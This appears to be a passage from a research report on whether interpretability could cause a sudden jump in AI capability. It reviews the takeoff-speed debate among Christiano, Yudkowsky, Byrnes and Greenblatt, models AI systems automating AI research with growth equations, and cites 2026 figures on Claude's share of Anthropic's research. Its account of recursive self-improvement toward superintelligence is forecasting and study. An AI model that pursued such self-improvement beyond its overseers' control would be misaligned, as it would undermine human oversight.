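AI Impacts lists some reasons people suspect this. Human intelligence evolved relatively quickly after the split from other apes. Some people find it conceivable that the mental steps needed to play Go, combined with a way to move between subjects, would be enough for most intellectual work. Deep learning may already be the algorithm and need only more hardware and some adjustment.

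The group answers that evolution was not selecting for science or engineering, so how quickly humans became good at them is weak evidence of how hard they are. Much of the human advantage may also come from language, as Cannell argued. The group's main answer is that people have invented many simple things and large jumps have been rare. Even if simple inventions cause jumps more often than others, any one of them would still be unlikely to cause one.

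The argument also means different things depending on whether the simple algorithm is a method of learning or something that networks learn. The code for training a transformer is already short, and its results have improved fairly steadily as hardware grew. A short learning method can still produce a complicated network with billions of weights, and rewriting that network might save little. Interpretability would cause a jump only if what networks learn is simple, or if studying trained networks revealed a much better way to learn.

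AI Impacts says it would find the argument compelling if there were a strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple even among simple inventions, and if it turned out that earlier searches had missed a tendency for very simple inventions to cause jumps.

Interpretability could provide evidence on how simple intelligence is. If a few mechanisms explained most of the reasoning in many different models, and a short program built from those mechanisms reasoned about as well as the models, the case that intelligence is simple would be much stronger. The evidence so far is mixed. Different networks share some mechanisms, but even networks trained on modular addition can learn different algorithms. The ten largest events offer little support for the idea that simple inventions cause jumps, since most were huge or expensive projects and few began with a simple new idea. A better test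 would start from a list of simple inventions, chosen without regard to how suddenly they improved anything, and count how many caused jumps.

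## What interpretability changes in the debate on takeoff speed

The people who have argued longest about takeoff speed, the time AI would need to get from human-level ability to far beyond it, rarely mention interpretability. They disagree about how useful an incomplete version of an invention is, how many people are looking for the same improvements, and how much compute the best AI needs. Findings about trained networks affect all three, most of all if AI systems do the research.

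### Christiano: slightly worse versions come first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AGI first, and that system will already transform the world.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano expects world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, to double within four years before it first doubles within one year. Annual growth would then pass through about 19% on its way from 3% to 100%, which is slow only compared with a sudden jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that Tom Davidson, who worked on Forethought's estimate of how far software can improve, forecast about three years between AI that can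 do 20% of jobs and AI that can do all of them.

In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that big jumps happen where few people have been trying. AlphaGo looked sudden because a large, well-funded team at DeepMind took over a problem that had mostly occupied individual programmers. He expected companies to be spending so much on AI by the time of AGI that nobody could find an easy improvement the others had missed. If a prototype could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, he argued, an earlier system could have done it in a month and would have reached superintelligence first.

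He gave no special role to understanding trained networks, but his argument applies to it. Before anyone could rewrite a whole network, someone could rewrite part of one and sell the result. Amdahl's law partly supports this. A network that was 90% rewritten could run almost ten times faster, and companies would surely use it. But rewriting the last 10% could bring a much larger gain, so a valuable early version doesn't rule out a large final step.

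The argument also depends on many people already searching for improvements. Few people work full time on interpretability, and Christiano would expect jumps to be more likely in such a small field. He would presumably add that funding would increase rapidly after the first large gain.

### Yudkowsky: an insight that others miss

Yudkowsky replied that an early version often has almost none of the final version's effect, even when it uses nearly all of the same technology. He knew of no cryptocurrency that had used 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly 80% as well as their successful plane. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was close to doing so but produced very little power.

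He also doubted that heavy spending on AI would make the search thorough. Decisive work often happens at the edge of a large field. The Wright brothers, for example, worked on flight while other people spent far more on other ways to travel. Companies could invest a trillion dollars in AI while only one small team tried the method that mattered. He allowed that AGI might come from many small innovations along a well-known path, but saw no reason to assume it would.

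His picture of self-improvement assumes that an AI has documentation of how it works, which interpretability could supply. He considers such self-improvement unlike anything in human history, because people have never had documentation of their own brains or been able to copy themselves and test changes. A trained AI system could copy itself, but its weights do not document its algorithms. Unless someone explained those algorithms, the system would have to improve itself much as companies improve models now, with better training methods and data.

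Christiano predicted in 2021 that coding assistants would start out poor, improve in steps, and greatly speed up programming before any takeoff. They have since done roughly that. This counts only mildly against Yudkowsky, who said that neither five years of stagnation nor a sudden leap would surprise him much. The four-year doubling of world output that Christiano expects has not happened, so the central disagreement remains open.

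### Byrnes: a different kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, expects a much sharper takeoff than most researchers who study language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never become superintelligent, but that a system with a learning algorithm like the brain's will.

Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which consists of about 100 million similar units. He thinks it starts with random connections and runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout. Humans used the same brain design to invent farming, science and computers, none of which their ancestors needed to survive. The design also has to fit in the genome, which is fairly small. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so he concludes that at least one powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

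He guesses that such a system could learn to human level on about one gaming GPU, with 1,000 times less compute than companies used to train language models in 2022. He estimates that GPT-4's training took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so such a system would need about 2 × 10^22. If the largest training runs now use about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, that is 150,000 times less. If algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed by 3× a year, this reduction equals almost 11 years of progress. That meets AI Impacts' definition of a moderate discontinuity, even without counting the system's greater ability.

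He expects little warning. Once such a system did anything impressive, developers might need only 0 to 30 person-years of work to reach superintelligence, which he thinks would take two years at most. A single training run might go from the first impressive result to superintelligence in the same week. He did not know when someone would discover the algorithm, but guessed it would take 5 to 25 years.

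Language models gain ability quickly by imitating human text, but he thinks this limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, like game-playing programs that train only against themselves. Reaching human level would be most of the work, and going beyond it would need little more than extra training. This would make takeoff fast even if the AI did none of the research.

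Byrnes gives almost no role to understanding trained networks. He fears what would happen if someone understood the brain, because of what he calls a "neuroscience overhang". Scientists have published about 100,000 papers on the details of how the brain works, and he thinks developers could use those details quickly once someone understood its general method. Interpretability could produce a similar stock of findings, each of little use until one idea connected them.

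Byrnes's system would be only partly designed. People would write its learning algorithm because they understood it, but its knowledge and skills would still form in training. Interpretability would lead to such a system only if studying trained networks revealed a better learning algorithm. Byrnes also complains that some people trying to replace language models call their work interpretability, which makes it sound safe. Making a new kind of network that is easy to read is capability research if the network is also more powerful.

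In an interview in early 2026, he said that language models had become more capable than he would have expected. He still expected them to struggle with long stretches of work that build new concepts on other new concepts. If so, they might explain simple parts of a network but fail on parts that need ideas no one has had. The interview predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the models in the network-reading experiments described earlier.

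### The replies to Byrnes

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that a new kind of AI would also pass through weaker versions. Developers would combine it with language models and first get it working with huge amounts of compute. He expected someone to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. He also pointed out that a simple idea can take years to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but developing that core into current systems took a lot of research.

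Byrnes answered that his short estimate covers only the period after the new system can do things that language models cannot. Weaker versions would exist, but few people would notice them because language models would be better. He also doubted that adding imitation of human text would help a brain-like system learn.

Greenblatt used the board game Go to estimate how long AI might take to cross the human range. From the training of AlphaGo Zero, he calculated that going from a skilled player, about 2 standard deviations above the median, to a strongly superhuman one, 7.5 above it, would take 30 to 300 times more compute. He expected AI in general to improve more slowly, by about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute when it matches the best people. At that rate, the same gain of 5.5 standard deviations would take about 38,000 times more compute.

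If effective compute grows 10× a year, crossing the gap in Go takes one and a half to two and a half years, and crossing the gap in general ability takes about four and a half. A 1,000× gain near human level that could all go into training a better system would cross the whole gap in Go at once, or about two-thirds of the gap in general ability. The same gain several years earlier would bring human-level AI sooner but would not shorten the takeoff.

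Greenblatt forecast a takeoff of six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade. He put the chance that a small team with little compute would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks at about 3%. He guessed that a sudden algorithmic jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress, which he equated with perhaps 400× in effective compute, had about a 10% chance of happening before AI can fully automate AI research and a 20% chance of happening at any point before extremely powerful superintelligence. These are personal judgments, which he called unsettled, but they concern almost exactly the kind of jump this report is about.

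Another commenter argued that evolution improves animals through small changes, each of which must be useful when it appears. If the brain's algorithm has 20 important components, each one probably helped on its own, so developers who rediscovered them one at a time should see steady improvement.

Someone else replied that copying a finished machine is different from evolving it. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder working engines, but a person copying a modern one piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the last piece was in place. Reverse-engineering a trained network also means copying a finished machine, so a half-finished copy may not be useful, even though training improved the original in small steps.

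Other readers doubted that a better learning algorithm would appear soon, because neuroscientists have looked for the brain's method for a long time and several alternatives to the transformer now match it without clearly beating it. Greenblatt replied to the first point that many more people will be able to experiment with as much compute as a person uses in a lifetime of learning. He estimates that this much compute costs about $200,000 now and will cost about $30,000 in five years.

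### A simple model of AI systems that improve AI

The people in this debate mostly agree that AI systems will eventually do AI research, but disagree about whether progress would then accelerate. Economists often study this with a model of how research produces ideas:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × L^λ

A is the level of software, measured by its efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises over time. L is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.6, twice the effort gives about 1.5 times the progress, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

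growth rate = L^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 0.5 and effort stays the same, software that is four times better improves half as fast.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, because the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems, and slows down if β is greater.

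The table shows how much software would improve under three values of λ−β, starting from 3× a year. That rate comes from research by people, so it is only a convenient starting point.

| Time | λ−β = −0.1 | λ−β = 0 | λ−β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.8× | 3× | 3.2× |
| 3 years | 17× | 27× | 55× |
| 5 years | 80× | 243× | 2,900× |
| 8 years | 550× | 6,600× | 1.5 billion× |

In the last column, software becomes infinitely good after about nine years. Software has some ceiling, so the formula is no longer realistic by then. The first year's figures are so similar that nobody could tell from a year of data which column described the world. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads on average to slightly less than one more and grows if it leads to slightly more than one. The growth model has a similar threshold, but growth just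 above it takes years to look different from growth just below it.

### What a sudden gain does to later progress

If a company suddenly makes its software 1,000 times more efficient by rewriting a network, the growth rate of its software efficiency changes by a factor of 1,000^(λ−β). If λ−β is 0.1, the growth rate roughly doubles, so software that had been improving 3× a year starts improving about 9× a year. If λ−β is −0.1, the growth rate roughly halves, and the same software improves about 1.7× a year.

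Ordinary progress would have had the same effect once it reached the same level. With λ−β at 0.1, software would have improved 1,000× in about four and a half years anyway, so the jump moves the company forward that far on the same curve. With λ−β at −0.1, the jump moves it forward about nine years. In this model, no one-off gain, however large, can turn a slowing trend into an accelerating one.

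Davidson and Houlden estimate that the ratio of the exponents λ and β is about 1.2, with a wide range from 0.4 to 3.6. Progress accelerates when this ratio is above 1. The table shows the effect of a 1,000× gain under their estimates, assuming that λ is 0.6.

| λ ÷ β | β | λ−β | Growth rate after a 1,000× gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | −0.9 | About 500 times slower |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | About 2 times faster |
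| 3.6 | 0.17 | 0.43 | About 20 times faster |

The same gain could therefore bring progress close to a halt or set off an intelligence explosion, and current evidence does not show which is more likely. Davidson and Houlden estimated a roughly 60% chance that AI systems doing AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into less than one.

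The effect of the jump also depends on when it comes. If people still did all the research at that point, L would not rise with A. With β at 0.5, the growth rate would fall by a factor of about 32, from 3× a year to about 3.5% a year, because the jump would have used up the easier ideas while the number of researchers stayed the same.

The history of the transformer suggests this is too pessimistic. By the same formula, the roughly 91× gain that Forethought attributes to the transformer at its introduction should have made later progress more than nine times slower unless research effort rose about 40-fold. Yet algorithms kept improving quickly after 2017. Companies did hire many more researchers, but the transformer also made new improvements possible, which the formula leaves out. A network rewritten from a detailed understanding might likewise make further improvements possible.

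### Understanding that makes later ideas easier to find

Interpretability could also speed up research without making software better immediately. Economists represent this with a number k in front of the formula:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × L^λ

A higher k means that the same effort produces more progress. If a finding doubles k, the growth rate is twice what it would otherwise have been at every later level of software, whether or not λ is greater than β. When λ−β is 0.1, a 1,000× jump also doubles the growth rate. When λ−β is −0.1, doubling k still speeds up research, but the jump slows it down.

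A finding could also lower β by making ideas harder to exhaust. If λ is 0.6, reducing β from 0.7 to 0.5 changes λ−β from −0.1 to 0.1, so a slowing trend starts to accelerate. This would change takeoff more than any one-off gain, but researchers would probably notice it only gradually.

The tests that came out of the work on induction heads had some of this effect. A test that helps people reject bad designs sooner is worth more when many researchers use it, and AI companies may soon have far more AI systems doing research than they now have employees. But trial and error could have led to many of the same methods, so past findings probably raised k only modestly.

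### When compute is fixed

The model assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research, but they also need chips to test their ideas. If the number of chips is fixed, more researchers have to share them. One way to include this is to make research effort depend on both AI labour and experimental compute:

L = (AI labour)^a × (experimental compute)^(1−a)

Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much labour matters. With compute fixed, effort grows only as A^a, so progress accelerates only if a × λ is greater than β. If a is 0.5, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then a × λ is 0.3 and progress slows down. A 1,000× increase in A would then cut the growth rate to about a quarter. If every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute for experiments, extra researchers add nothing.

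More efficient software offsets some of this by reducing the compute each experiment needs. How much it helps depends on whether small experiments are enough. Barnett's catalogue suggests that they are often enough to invent a method, but some gains appear only at large scale, which suggests that judging a method often requires larger experiments.

Interpretability could weaken the limit because studying a trained network takes much less compute than training one. If studying existing networks could replace many training experiments, labour would matter more. In the example above, raising a from 0.5 to 0.9 brings a × λ to 0.54, slightly above β, so progress accelerates. It's unclear how many training experiments interpretability could replace, since researchers usually still have to train a new design to find out whether it works.

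The limit also weakens if the number of chips grows. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two kinds of feedback. Progress in one area of research helps the others, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of research elsewhere led to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result if AI took over further tasks quickly enough. The simulation shows what follows from its assumptions and does not forecast a date.

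### When AI systems do the interpretability

AI systems that do the research could make a gradual path to understanding much steeper. In the earlier example, people explained half of the remaining unexplained part of a network each year, and the rewritten network's speed roughly doubled each year. Suppose instead that AI systems do the work and improve as they go, so that each halving takes 30% less time than the one before. If the first halving takes a year, all ten take about 3.2 years. The last five take less than six months, during which the network goes from about 31 times as fast as the original to about 500 times as fast. That 16× gain equals two and a half years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

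The trend continues unbroken in this example, but users who saw a new model only twice a year would see something close to a jump. The assumption that each halving takes less time than the last may be wrong. If the difficulty of explaining the remaining parts of a network grows faster than the AI systems improve, each halving will take longer than the last.

Interpretability may still suit AI researchers better than many other kinds of research, because they can easily test many explanations by substituting them for parts of a network. This helps them find explanations, but a new explanation might not lead to a better design.

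### What the evidence from 2026 shows

By 2026, many people were using "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems that help to build better AI systems. In July, METR (2026), a research group that measures AI abilities, published a note by two economists who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They wrote that people define the term in very different ways, which has caused much confusion. They study it mainly to find out whether AI capabilities, which have grown quickly for five years, will grow even faster.

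*From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that researchers use "self-improvement" to mean several things. In some papers a model revises its own answer, and in others researchers train a model on data it produced. Neither requires anyone to understand the weights, so AI systems could speed up AI research considerably while interpretability remained a small part of the effort.

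Anthropic has published the most detailed figures from inside a company. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before Anthropic previewed its coding tool, Claude Code. In 2026, code output per person reached eight times its earlier level.

Writing eight times as much code speeds up research by much less than eight times. If researchers spend half their time coding, making that half eight times faster speeds up their work by only about 1.8×, by Amdahl's law. With λ at 0.6, the growth rate would rise by about 40%, so software that had been improving 3× a year would improve about 4.7× a year. Even this may be too high, because easier coding can lead people to write code they would not otherwise have needed.

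In September 2026, Anthropic reported a broader measure. It estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervise the work. If that share took no human time and the rest went no faster, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure needs an outside check. The rise over six months matters more than the level, because at that pace people would lead only a minority of the work within another few months.

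Neither measure shows how much of this work is interpretability, or whether AI-led research produces better models. To detect a feedback loop, outsiders would need to know how much each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, how long a generation takes, and how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Growing budgets and computing power can also speed up progress without any feedback from AI.
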